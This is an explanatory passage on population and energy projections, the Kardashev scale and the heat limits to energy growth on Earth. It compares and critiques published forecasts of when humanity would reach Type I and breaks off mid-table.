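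Several lower projections put the peak about thirty years earlier. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* cites the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, in which the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue that fertility is likely already below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces its parents. Their model has a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026). An earlier study in *The Lancet* projected 8.8 billion people in 2100 (Taipei Times, 2020).

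Replacement fertility is about 2.1 children per woman where few children die, and slightly higher for the world as a whole. World fertility fell from 2.6 in 2007 to 2.2 in 2025, so it is at or just below replacement. The dispute is mainly about what happens next. The UN's model assumes that very low fertility will recover somewhat, and Tom Murphy complains on Do the Math that it has predicted such rebounds in successive editions while births kept falling. The latest Chinese figures partly support him. China recorded 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, against 6.2 in the UN's main projection and 4.7 in its low scenario, which puts the actual rate 40% of the way from the main projection to the low scenario.

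Small differences in fertility produce large differences in population. In one set of projections that Mullan and Haqq-Misra plot, an extra half a child per mother raises the population in 2100 to almost 17 billion. Their most extreme case, in which fertility never falls, gives about 25 billion. Recent birth figures make both very unlikely.

### Why the population keeps growing for decades

A population can keep growing for half a century after fertility drops to replacement, an effect demographers call population momentum. When births have been rising for a long time, young people outnumber old people, so births far exceed deaths even if those young people have only two children each. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* attributes most population growth until the 2080s to momentum, although more than two-thirds of people already live in countries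 with fertility below replacement.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that everyone in a country has children at about 30 and dies at 90. The country has 9 million people under 30, 6 million aged 30 to 60 and 4 million over 60, and its fertility immediately falls to replacement level.

| Years later | Under 30 | 30 to 60 | Over 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 million | 6 million | 4 million | 19 million |
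| 30 | 9 million | 9 million | 6 million | 24 million |
| 60 | 9 million | 9 million | 9 million | 27 million |

The population grows by 42% after fertility reaches replacement, then stops growing. If each new generation were 10% smaller than the last, the total would still rise for sixty years, to about 24 million, before falling.

Momentum also works in reverse, because a population that has shrunk for decades has few young adults and so keeps shrinking for some time even if fertility recovers. KC (2026), in *Humanity after the peak*, extends the population scenarios that climate researchers use from 2100 to 2300. IIASA, the research institute where KC works, summarizes the results in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). In the central scenario, women eventually have 1.75 children on average. The population falls by only 2.4% between its peak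 around 2080 and the end of the century, but then by a further 58% by 2300, to 4.2 billion. The later decline averages about 0.4% a year.

Projections this far ahead are very uncertain. The scenarios that KC studied range from about 1 billion people in 2300 to more than 15 billion. Another study, described in Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, gives a 95% range of 2.3 to 25.8 billion. The spread comes mostly from assumptions about fertility two centuries ahead, for which nobody has evidence.

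The slowdown in population growth directly slows the growth of total energy use. The table assumes that energy per person keeps growing by 0.8% a year, as it has since 1965.

| Period | Population, growth per year | Total energy use, growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–2024 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 2025–2085, UN main projection | 0.4% | 1.2% | 57 years |
| 2100–2300, KC's central scenario | −0.4% | 0.4% | about 170 years |

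Starting from 20 terawatts (TW), the middle row leads to about 42 TW in 2085, whereas steady growth of 2% a year would give 66 TW. Slower population growth alone therefore lowers the exponential forecast by more than a third. Energy use can still grow while the population shrinks. *Does peak population mean peak energy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, also makes this point. In the last row, energy use grows because energy per person rises faster than the population falls. The forecast for the next century therefore depends mostly on energy per person.

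### Does falling fertility need more energy?

The population forecast and the energy forecast may not be independent. DeLong, Burger and Hamilton (2010), in *Current Demographics Suggest Future Energy Supplies Will Be Inadequate*, argued that population growth would stop only if people used far more energy. They plotted each country's population growth between 2000 and 2005 against its energy use per person in 2003, and fitted the line

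growth rate = 0.0553 − 0.0058 × ln(e)

with e in watts per person. Each doubling of energy per person goes with growth about 0.4 percentage points lower. At 500 watts the line gives growth of 1.9% a year, at 2,500 watts 1.0%, and at 13,131 watts zero. The 95% confidence interval for that last figure is wide, from 10,590 to 21,150 watts.

Energy powers hospitals and water supplies and helps to produce more food, all of which lower death rates. The effect on births is harder to explain. DeLong and colleagues suggest that parents in developed countries have fewer children because raising each one takes more time and money, but they acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear. In their data, birth rates fall faster than death rates as energy use rises, so the two rates become equal at a high level of energy use.

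If the population levelled off only once energy use reached 13 kilowatts (kW) per person, 10 billion people would use about 130 TW, more than six times today's total. DeLong and colleagues thought such a supply unrealistic, so they predicted that, contrary to the UN projections of the time, the population would not level off by mid-century. On this view, energy use could not stay low while the population stabilised.

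The contradiction holds only if energy use itself lowers population growth, and a pattern across countries cannot establish that. Countries that use more energy per person also tend to have higher incomes, more schooling and lower child mortality. Any of these could reduce births, and a regression on energy alone would attribute their effects to energy. DeLong and colleagues also found a relationship between average energy use and average population growth over time, but any two steady trends correlate, which is also a weakness of DeLong and Burger's scaling exponents.

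Some countries don't fit this relationship. DeLong and colleagues left out the oil-producing states of the Middle East, where energy use is very high and the population was growing fast. In the former Soviet countries of Eastern Europe, population growth was low for their level of energy use. So a population could grow fast at high energy use, or not grow at all at much lower use.

Population momentum also distorts the 13 kW figure. A country's growth rate in 2000–2005 depended on how many young adults it had, and therefore on births twenty or thirty years earlier. A country whose fertility had just fallen to replacement would still have been growing, so on the chart it would have looked as if it needed more energy.

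Events since 2010 also count against the idea that energy use has to rise before fertility falls. World fertility has fallen almost to replacement while the average person uses about 2.3 kW, less than a fifth of the supposed requirement. The fitted line gives population growth of 0.6% a year at Europe's energy use of about 4.9 kW per person, but Europe's population peaked around 2021. DeLong and colleagues also assumed that rich countries would keep 85% of the world's energy, which left people in developing countries with 0.47 kW each in 2050, but Asia already averages 1.8 kW per person.

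Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick analysed 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found that the recent fall in fertility is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. This reverses the old pattern. They estimated a separate trend for each country, and 219 of these were negative, with none levelling off. Thailand, a middle-income country, has a fertility rate of 0.8 children per woman, according to Derek Thompson's interview with Fernández-Villaverde, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. At that rate each generation is less than two-fifths as large as the one before. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the richest nations may end up with the highest fertility, though still below replacement.

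They are much less sure of the cause. They conjecture that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and that this way of life has reached countries with low incomes. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the pattern shows that fertility can fall a long way without high energy use. Energy still matters, because cheap fuel and fertiliser helped to lower death rates and a severe energy shortage could raise them again. But a population of about 10 billion does not need 13 kW per person to stop growing, so a much lower ceiling on total energy use is possible.

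### Where energy per person has stopped rising

Energy use per person in rich countries stopped rising about half a century ago. It levelled off at about 12 kW in the United States and, by Fischer-Kowalski and colleagues' estimates, at an average of 8.9 kW across the industrial core countries. Incomes kept growing, so a lack of money doesn't explain the plateau.

The level of the plateau varies among rich societies. North Americans use about twice as much energy per person as Europeans. Some of the flattening also comes from importing goods rather than making them. The plateau is therefore good evidence that energy use per person no longer rises quickly at high incomes, but weaker evidence for any particular number of kilowatts.

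Elsewhere energy use per person is still climbing. Among the industrial population of developing countries, it had reached about 3.1 kW by 2010. China's coal use surged around 2005. Africans still average 0.5 kW, less than a tenth of what Europeans and North Americans use, and most future population growth will be in Africa.

Murphy estimates on Do the Math when world energy use will peak. He multiplies each region's projected population by its current energy use per person, which he holds constant. The first projection in the table uses the UN's 2022 population forecast, in which the population peaks in 2086 at 10.4 billion. The second assumes that recent declines in fertility continue and that survival rates stay at their 2023 level.

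| Region | Power per person | Total today | Peak with UN fertility | Peak with Murphy's fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.5 kW | 0.8 TW | 2.0 TW in 2130 | 1.2 TW in 2075 |
| Asia | 1.8 kW | 8.6 TW | 9.6 TW in 2056 | 8.8 TW in 2036 |
| Latin America | 2.2 kW | 1.5 TW | 1.6 TW in 2055 | 1.5 TW in 2039 |
| Europe | 4.9 kW | 3.6 TW | 3.7 TW in 2022 | 3.7 TW in 2021 |
| Oceania | 5.4 kW | 0.3 TW | 0.4 TW in 2109 | 0.3 TW in 2071 |
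| North America | 9.9 kW | 3.8 TW | 4.4 TW in 2094 | 3.9 TW in 2036 |
| World | 2.3 kW | 18.5 TW | 20.5 TW in 2061 | 19.0 TW in 2036 |

With the UN's figures, energy use peaks 25 years before population does. By then the extra people are mostly in Africa, where each person uses little energy, while population is already falling in regions that use more per person. Multiplying total population by world average energy use per person would miss this.

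The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that energy use per person stays constant. Murphy justifies this by noting that the world's fossil fuel use per person has been fairly flat since 1970, and he expects it to fall. But the flat average combines a plateau in rich countries with growth in Asia. If 4 billion Africans came to use as much energy per person as Europeans do now, Africa alone would use about 20 TW, more than the whole world uses in Murphy's table.

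Wood Mackenzie lets energy per person change and still expects an early peak. It forecasts that primary energy use will rise by 8% to 717 exajoules (EJ), or 22.7 TW, in 2035 and then fall to 672 EJ by 2060. The UN expects 10.0 billion people in 2060, so the average person would use 67 gigajoules a year, or 2.1 kW. Wood Mackenzie's figure for today works out at about 2.6 kW, which is higher than the Energy Institute's 2.3 kW because it counts energy more broadly. Between now and 2060, population would grow by about a fifth and energy per person would fall by about a sixth.

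Much of that fall could happen without people getting less heat, light or transport. Wood Mackenzie expects electricity use to double by 2060, and replacing fuel-burning power stations with wind and solar can lower reported primary energy use while useful energy per person keeps rising.

### How much energy 10 billion people would use

A rough ceiling on world energy use needs only the two factors, population and energy per person. For 10 billion people at 2.5 kW each, it is

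10¹⁰ people × 2,500 watts = 2.5 × 10¹³ watts = 25 TW

The logarithm of 2.5 × 10¹³ is 13.4, so Sagan's formula gives K = 0.74, barely above today's 0.73. If everyone used 10 kW, about as much as North Americans do now, the total would be 100 TW and K would be 0.80.

| Population | Power per person | Total | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion (KC's central scenario for 2300) | 2.5 kW | 10.5 TW | 0.70 |
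| 9 billion | 2.5 kW | 22.5 TW | 0.74 |
| 10 billion | 2.5 kW | 25 TW | 0.74 |
| 10 billion | 5 kW, about the European level | 50 TW | 0.77 |
| 10 billion | 10 kW, the North American level | 100 TW | 0.80 |
| 15 billion | 10 kW | 150 TW | 0.82 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 kW | 10,000 TW | 1.00 |

Type I on Sagan's scale is 10¹⁶ watts, so 10 billion people would have to use 1 megawatt each. That is 400 times the present average and 100 times the North American level, or the energy in about 2,500 litres of petrol per person every day. Burger, Weinberger and Marquet (2017), in *Extra-metabolic energy use and the rise in human hyper-density*, put the energy use of hunter-gatherers at about 120 watts per person, which is the power of the body itself, and that of the most developed nations at more than 10,000 watts. Technology has therefore raised energy use per person by a factor of about 85 in the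 places where it is highest. Reaching Type I would require a slightly larger increase again from that level, and everyone would have to reach it.

This result depends on the assumption that energy per person levels off. Population has little effect, since having 10 billion people instead of 9 billion changes the total by only about a tenth. Even the 15 billion people in KC's highest scenario would each need to use two-thirds of a megawatt to reach Type I. But if energy per person kept growing by 0.8% a year, as it has since 1965, it would pass 10 kW in about 170 years and 1 megawatt in about 750. Total energy use would then pass 25 and 100 TW instead of levelling off at either.

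The best evidence for the assumption that energy use per person will level off is that rich countries have got richer for half a century without using more energy per person. That record is shorter than the one behind the 1960 hyperbola and covers a minority of the world's people. It shows that people eventually want little more car travel, heating or household appliances. A new use of energy with no such limit would raise the ceiling, even with a falling population.

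## Extrapolating the curve to the Kardashev scale

Published estimates of when humanity will reach Type I range from the early twenty-second century to the year 6498. Most of that spread comes from different assumptions about the growth rate and about how much power Type I requires, with very little due to differences in the energy data.

### Kardashev's calculation

Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, quotes the definitions from Kardashev's 1964 paper on radio signals between civilisations. Type I was close to the Earth's level at the time, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II harnessed the energy of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III used energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. In Kardashev's scheme, civilisations like ours would listen for broadcasts from Types II and III.

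The time needed to grow from one power to another at a steady rate r is

t = ln(P_target / P_now) / r

Kardashev assumed that energy use grows 1% a year. Type II needs 10¹⁴ times the power of Type I. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁴ is 32.2, so growing from Type I to Type II takes about 3,200 years at that rate. Type III needs 10²⁵ times the power of Type I, which takes about 5,800 years.

The 1% growth rate was an assumption, well below the 3% to 4% projection Kardashev quoted and less than half the rate that followed.

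A low growth rate was enough for his argument, because a few thousand years is very short compared with the billions of years that stars last. Even at 0.1% a year, the climb to Type II would take only about 32,000 years. If civilisations' energy use keeps growing exponentially, however slowly, old ones should use enormous amounts of energy, but the argument fails if growth is linear. Kardashev described his estimates as "of no more than a tentative nature".

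### Competing thresholds for Type I

By Kardashev's definition, humanity passed Type I long ago and now uses almost five times as much power as he specified. Most later writers say humanity has yet to reach Type I because they set a higher threshold. Sagan set it at 10¹⁶ watts. He described this as power used for interstellar communication, but his rating of about 0.7 for humanity makes sense only for total energy use. The physicist Michio Kaku defines Type I as using all the sunlight that strikes a planet, which for Earth is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

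Two forecasts use their own thresholds for Type I. Marc Millis's *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* sets it at 2.1 × 10¹⁶ watts, which he describes as all the solar energy reaching the Earth. Jiang and Das's *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) uses 2.03 × 10¹⁷ watts.

| Type I threshold | Power | Multiple of 20 TW | Years away at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev: Earth's power use in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² W | 0.2 | already passed |
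| Sagan | 10¹⁶ W | 500 | 310 |
| Millis | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ W | 1,050 | 350 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 8,500 | 450 |
| Jiang and Das | 2.03 × 10¹⁷ W | about 10,000 | 460 |

Millis's figure is about eight times too low for what it is meant to measure. He multiplied 164 watts per square metre, roughly the average sunlight at ground level, by the area of the Earth's disc. But that average is already taken over the whole globe, day and night. Multiplying it by the globe's surface area, which is four times the disc's, gives 8.4 × 10¹⁶ watts. The remaining factor of two comes from sunlight that the air, clouds and ground absorb or reflect.

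Jiang and Das's figure is too high for the Earth. They averaged the starlight that falls on known planets that might be habitable, grouped by type of star, and calculated a range of one standard deviation either side of each average. For stars like the Sun, the range is 2.0 to 2.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, and they took the lower end as humanity's target. They put the sunlight reaching the Earth at 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, so to meet the target humanity would have to use 17% more power than the planet receives.

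### How sensitive the date is

The table applies the formula to a starting point of 20 TW. The last row assumes that power use rises by a constant 0.244 TW a year, the slope of Gurovich's straight line.

| Growth in power use | Years to 10¹⁶ W | Years to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | Years to 10²⁶ W (Sagan's Type II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 620 | 905 | 2,925 |
| 1.5% a year | 415 | 605 | 1,950 |
| 2% a year | 310 | 450 | 1,460 |
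| 3% a year | 207 | 300 | 975 |
| 0.244 TW a year | 41,000 | 700,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

The projected date for reaching Type I depends much less on the starting total than on the threshold and the growth rate. Changing the starting total by 8%, the difference between two ways of counting electricity, moves the date by about four years at 2% growth. Replacing Sagan's threshold with the total sunlight reaching Earth adds 140 years at that rate. Researchers have fitted growth rates of 2.0% to 2.6% a year to past world data, and across that range the wait for Sagan's Type I falls from 310 years to 240.

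All the percentage rows assume that the rate never falls. Suppose instead that growth starts at rate r₀ and that the rate itself shrinks by a fraction d each year. Energy use then levels off at a multiple of its starting value:

P_final / P_now = e^(r₀ / d)

If growth starts at 2% a year and the rate halves every century, d is about 0.0069 and energy use levels off at about 360 TW, 18 times its starting value. To reach 10¹⁶ watts from the same start, the rate must take at least 215 years to halve. The actual growth rate since 2000 has been less than half that of the 1960s, although it has been fairly steady since 1980.

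### What the published forecasts assume

The simplest forecasts extend a single growth rate. Kaku assumed 3% a year and put Type I 100 to 200 years away, as Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *Avoiding the Great Filter*. At that rate, the world would use only about 400 TW after one century and would reach Sagan's threshold after about two. It would take 300 years to reach Kaku's own threshold, which is all the Earth's sunlight.

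Namboodiripad and Nimal (2021) projected that humanity will reach Type I in 2347 by extending past values of K in a straight line, which amounts to growth in power of about 1.9% a year. Mullan and Haqq-Misra got about 2260 because they used a faster rate of 2.6% a year. *The Search for Technosignatures* gets about 2500 from the trend since 1975, partly because it defines Type I as about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts.

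Four other forecasts use more detailed methods. The figures for the year 2060 come from applying each forecast's growth rates, except for *2060*, which gives its own figures.

| Forecast | Where the growth rate comes from | Energy counted | Power use in 2060 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millis | Data for 1980–2007 | Traded fuels and electricity | 43 TW | Type I in 2390 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Data for renewables, an IEA scenario for nuclear power, climate policy for fossil fuels | IEA total, including firewood | about 9 TW | Type I in 2371 |
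| *2060* | A model trained on past data and fed with official projections | Traded fuels, with electricity converted to equivalent fuel | 30 TW | K = 0.7474 in 2060 |
| Jiang and Das | Data for renewables, a market projection for nuclear power | Mainly renewables and nuclear power | 4 TW from renewables alone | Type I in 2271 |

The dates given by Millis and by Jiang and colleagues are only 19 years apart, but their forecasts for 2060 differ almost five-fold, so at least one must be badly wrong within a few decades. Any two forecasts in which energy use grows by about 2% a year for centuries will give similar dates, whatever happens in the first fifty years.

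### Millis's extrapolation from past growth

Millis set out to estimate when humanity could launch an interstellar mission, and he calculated dates for the Kardashev types only for comparison. His yearly growth rates for 1980 to 2007 average 1.89%, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. Adding and subtracting the standard deviation gives 3.62% and 0.16%, the rates he used to calculate his early date of 2209 and his late date of 6498.

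That range overstates the uncertainty in the long-run rate. It is based on the standard deviation, which measures how much growth varies from year to year, and good and bad years largely cancel out over centuries. If successive years are correlated as strongly as in Gurovich's data, 27 yearly rates are equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the uncertainty in the average is 1.73 / √13, or about 0.5 points. Rates within that uncertainty, 1.4% to 2.4%, give dates from about 2310 to 2520.

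Even this narrower range covers only errors in measuring past growth. Millis acknowledges that resources might run out but argues that new energy sources are just as likely to turn up, so he assumes a constant growth rate. 27 years of data can't show whether that assumption will hold for the next four centuries.

The forecast has been a little high so far. Growth of 1.89% a year from 500 exajoules (EJ) in 2007 gives 700 EJ in 2025. The Energy Institute's total for 2025 is 600 EJ, or about 650 EJ if hydro, wind and solar power are converted to equivalent fuel, which is probably closer to how Millis's data counted them. On that basis, energy use has grown by about 1.5% a year since 2007. At that rate, Millis's date would be about a century later.

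### Jiang and colleagues' climate-policy scenario

Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier forecasts for ignoring practical limits, and treat fossil fuels, nuclear power and renewables separately. Their steps are:

1. Fossil fuel use grows at its average rate since 1971 until 2030.
2. It then falls to 1% of its 2030 level by 2050, to meet the goal of net-zero emissions. The yearly decline speeds up from 2% in 2030 to 39% in 2050.
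3. Renewables grow by 2.17% a year, their average from 1971 to 2018.
4. Nuclear power grows by 2.47% a year, the IEA's most favourable scenario. Its average since 1971 was 7.53%, but from 1998 to 2017 it grew by only 0.55% a year.

In this model, world energy use would fall between 2030 and 2050 to little more than a third of today's level, or about 0.75 kilowatts per person, because renewables and nuclear power grow too slowly to replace fossil fuels. Renewables supplied about 2.6 TW in 2018, mostly from firewood and other biomass, and nuclear plants supplied about 0.9 TW. At the assumed rates, they reach about 7 TW together by 2050, when fossil fuels have almost gone. Electric cars and heat pumps waste less energy than the machines they replace, which would partly offset the drop, but much of the 7 TW would be firewood and reactor heat.

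Energy use then grows by about 2.25% a year for 320 years, until it reaches 10¹⁶ watts in 2371. The policy scenario covers only the first part of this period, so the date depends mostly on the exponential growth in the rest. If all energy use grew by 2.17% a year from 2018, humanity would reach Type I in about 2310, so phasing out fossil fuels delays it by only about sixty years.

The data since 2022 fit parts of the model. Fossil fuel use is still growing, as the model assumes it will until 2030. Carbon Brief reports records for every energy source in 2025, and coal use was 2.8% above its 2014 level, which some had taken for a peak. Nuclear power supplied 31 EJ in 2025, less than the model's figure of about 35 EJ. If nuclear power stayed flat, renewables alone would still reach 10¹⁶ watts by about 2400.

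The renewables rate is probably too low for the next few decades, because slow-growing firewood dominated the average. Wind and solar together grew by 18.3% in 2025. As their share rises, renewables as a whole will grow faster, but growth like that can't last for centuries either. Jiang and colleagues say their date may be too early, since it relies on an ideal nuclear growth rate and on cooperative governments.

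### The machine-learning forecast for 2060

*2060* forecasts energy use only four decades ahead. It criticises Namboodiripad and Nimal's straight line in K and, for its main forecast, predicts energy use directly. The method has three stages:

1. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns how energy use in 66 countries has varied with economic output, population, urbanisation and climate.
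2. The trained model takes official projections of these variables for 42 large countries and predicts their energy use.
3. A second statistical model predicts the 42 countries' share of the world total, which falls from 77% to 73%, and this scales their energy use up to a world total.

Economic output had the largest influence, more than six times that of population. The forecast is 928 to 940 EJ in 2060, or about 30 TW. That is close to the 29 TW that Gurovich's straight line reaches that year and well below the 41 TW that 2% annual growth would give. *2060* also describes its results as roughly linear. At that pace, Type I would be about 40,000 years away.

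The narrow range is misleading because it covers only the differences between four scenarios for society and the climate. The uncertainty in the 42 countries' share alone reaches 50% by about 2045. The model reproduced the 20% of the data that the researchers had held back, with an R² of 0.991, but this mainly tests how well it fills gaps in past data.

A random forest is also poorly suited to predicting growth. It averages examples from its training data, so it can't predict a value higher than the highest in that data. This may explain why the forecast rises in steps, by 8% between 2030 and 2035, by about 2% in each of the next two five-year periods, and then by 8% again. The same limit probably also makes growth in the largest economies look too slow.

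So far, though, the forecast has been 4% too high. It gives 674 to 677 EJ for 2025, only four years after the 2021 data it starts from, compared with about 650 EJ on the same accounting basis. The difference looks negligible in terms of K, which is 0.733 for the forecast and 0.731 for the 650 EJ figure.

*2060* also considers a scenario in which nuclear fusion arrives around 2060 and is assumed to speed up growth as much as the Second Industrial Revolution did. K then reaches 0.772 (about 52 TW) by 2100, compared with 0.753 (34 TW) without fusion. Even with fusion, energy use grows by only about 1.4% a year after 2060, less than the average since 1980.

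### Jiang and Das's date of 2271

The newest forecast gives one of the earliest dates, but its results contradict each other. Jiang and Das calculated four dates from two thresholds and two growth rates for nuclear power.

| Nuclear growth rate | Date for 10¹⁶ W | Date for 2.03 × 10¹⁷ W |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04% a year (from past data) | 2943 | 3234 |
| 1.57% a year (from a market projection) | 2635 | 2271 |

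In the second row, humanity reaches the higher threshold 364 years before the lower one, which is impossible if energy use is rising. Jiang and Das attribute the early date to a higher growth rate, but both dates in that row use the same rate. The first row is consistent, because a 20-fold increase takes 291 years at 1.04%. At the second row's rate of 1.57%, it takes 193 years, so the last date in that row should be about 2829.

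The paper's formula for renewables, an exponential fitted to data for 1990 to 2021, grows by about 4% a year. On its own, it passes 10¹⁶ watts in about 2256 and the higher threshold in about 2331, so the three later dates can't include it. The headline date of 2271 matches neither calculation. The paper appeared in October 2025, too recently for new energy data to test it, but these inconsistencies are reason enough not to use the 2271 date.

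### The scale as a rough guide

The scale's defenders mostly use it for purposes other than predicting dates. Ćirković (2016) defends it as a tool for searching for extraterrestrial intelligence, because a civilisation's power use largely determines whether astronomers could detect it. A factor-of-two error in a civilisation's power use is unimportant for this purpose, since each type spans a factor of ten billion. He writes the types with Arabic numerals, which allow values such as Type 2.5, and adds a Type 0 for communities without advanced technology.

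Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) similarly calls the thresholds arbitrary but acceptable as a first attempt at deciding what astronomers might look for. A Type I civilisation might be almost undetectable, while Types II and III could produce strong signals or visible structures.

This defence holds as long as the scale only sorts civilisations by power. It doesn't support estimates of how many civilisations have reached each type, because those depend on how energy use grows. A civilisation whose energy use levels off at 100 TW stays at 0.80 on the scale however old it becomes.

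The number also depends on what the scale measures. Sagan proposed a second scale for the information a civilisation stores, and estimated 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ bits for humanity in 1973. According to Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021), more recent estimates run from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ bits. If the scale starts at 10⁶ bits and each type spans ten powers of ten, as with energy, those estimates correspond to Types 1.2 and 1.9. Humanity would then already be past Type 1 on the information scale, whereas its energy use would have to double nine more times to reach Type 1 on the energy scale.

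The scale is harder to defend as a goal. Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* accepts it as "a crude guide" to how a civilisation might grow but criticises Elon Musk for wanting humanity to become Type II. It points out that a society able to build fusion reactors could meet almost any need we can now imagine without enclosing its star.

A study of solar panels as a sign of alien technology, described on Centauri Dreams, found that even very large populations would not need to cover their planet in panels to get enough power. A large future space telescope would need several hundred hours to detect panels on 23% of the land of an Earth-like planet 30 light years away.

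## Physical limits, and reasons growth could speed up

If people used 10¹⁶ watts on Earth, Sagan's threshold for a Type I civilization, the planet would warm by about 6°C even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer. This limits how much energy people can use at the Earth's surface, but it doesn't rule out faster growth before they reach the limit, or growth beyond Earth.

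### Nearly all energy ends as heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A power station releases much of its fuel's energy as heat straight away, and the electricity it generates turns to heat later. A car's motion warms its brakes and the air, and lamplight warms the walls it falls on. Replying to a reader on Do the Math, Murphy could think of only two exceptions: light that people beam into space, and energy stored in tall buildings and in ore lifted out of mines. Both are tiny. Even if only a tenth of the energy became heat, growth of 2% a year would make up the difference in 115 years.

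In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith estimate that fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release about 25 billion times the energy the world uses in a year. If energy use grew by 2% a year, this fuel would last about 1,000 years, but the heat would become dangerous in a little over 300.

For now, waste heat has a negligible effect on global temperature. Human energy use averages about 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7. Waste heat noticeably warms the air only in large, dense cities.

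### The warming from 10¹⁶ watts

A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much energy as it absorbs. The energy radiated rises with the fourth power of the temperature in kelvin, which is measured from absolute zero. Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance as

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. A is the albedo, the share of this light that the planet reflects, about 0.3. The 4 is there because a globe has four times the area of the disc that intercepts the light. Q is the waste heat per square metre, T the surface temperature, σ a physical constant, and τ a factor for the greenhouse effect.

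Without waste heat, the Earth's average temperature T₀ is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Dividing the equation by the same equation with Q = 0 removes τ and σ:

T / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / [S(1 − A)])^(1/4)

For 10¹⁶ watts, the calculation is:

1. The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so Q is 19.6 watts per square metre.
2. The sunlight absorbed is 1,360 × 0.7 / 4, or 238 watts per square metre.
3. Waste heat adds 19.6 / 238, or 8.2%, to the energy the planet must radiate.
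4. The fourth root of 1.082 is 1.020, so the temperature rises by 2.0% of 288 kelvin, or 5.8°C.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of power, and gives the time to reach each from 20 TW.

| Power from non-solar sources | Warming | Years away at 1% a year | Years away at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ W (today's total) | 0.01°C | – | – |
| 10¹⁵ W | 0.6°C | 390 | 195 |
| 10¹⁶ W | 5.8°C | 620 | 310 |
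| 2.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 12°C | 700 | 350 |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W (equal to the sunlight absorbed) | 54°C | 870 | 435 |

These figures are probably too low, because the formula keeps the albedo and the greenhouse effect constant. A warmer planet has less ice to reflect sunlight and more water vapour to trap heat. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with a climate simulation of the heat that the United States and western Europe might release in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. However, the oceans take a long time to warm, so the full effect would lag behind energy use by decades or more.

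### New energy and captured sunlight

The calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have reached the Earth's surface as heat, such as energy from coal, uranium or fusion, or sunlight collected in space and beamed to the ground. Wind turbines and dams add almost no heat, because the energy of wind and falling water would have turned to heat anyway. For the same reason, the 8,600 TW of sunlight on farmland doesn't warm the planet as 8,600 TW of fusion power would.

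Solar panels are in between. A panel darker than the ground beneath it absorbs light that would have gone back into space. If panels have an albedo Aₛ and absorb power P, the extra heat is

Q = P × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

Perfectly black solar panels on a planet with an albedo of 0.3 would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they absorb. If they turned all the sunlight they absorbed into useful power, generating 10¹⁶ watts would warm the Earth by about 1.8°C instead of 5.8°C.

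Real panels do less well, because they turn only about 20% of sunlight into electricity. To supply 10¹⁶ watts they would have to absorb five times that much light, which would add 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A nuclear plant releases about three watts of heat per watt of electricity, so solar power would still warm the planet about half as much. The added heat also depends on location, because panels would absorb a lot of extra light over a bright desert but little over the sea, which is already dark.

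Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that solar panels as reflective as the ground they replace would cause no warming. Energy use could then keep growing until the panels covered the planet.

### Three estimates of when growth must stop

Murphy's argument on Do the Math is about land as well as heat. He takes the sunlight the Earth absorbs, counts only the 28% he assigns to land, and assumes panels that are 20% efficient, which gives about 7,000 TW. Starting from 12 TW and growing by 2.3% a year, the world would need all of that power in 275 years, leaving no land to grow food. Using 100% efficient panels would add 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add another 55, for a total of 400 years.

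Murphy's starting point was low even in 2011, since the world had used about 16 TW in 2007. Starting from 20 TW, the land would run out in about 255 years, or about 345 years if energy use grew 1.7% a year, roughly the average since 1980.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra instead ask when the heat released by energy use would itself become a problem. They count this direct heating as important once it reaches about a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which they round to 10¹⁶ watts. Energy use would reach that level in about 2260 if it grew 2.6% a year, and in about 2330 if it grew 2%. They take their limit for human survival, 12°C of warming, from research on heat stress in mammals.

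| Source of energy | Power that causes 12°C of warming | Date at 2.6% a year | Date at 2% a year |
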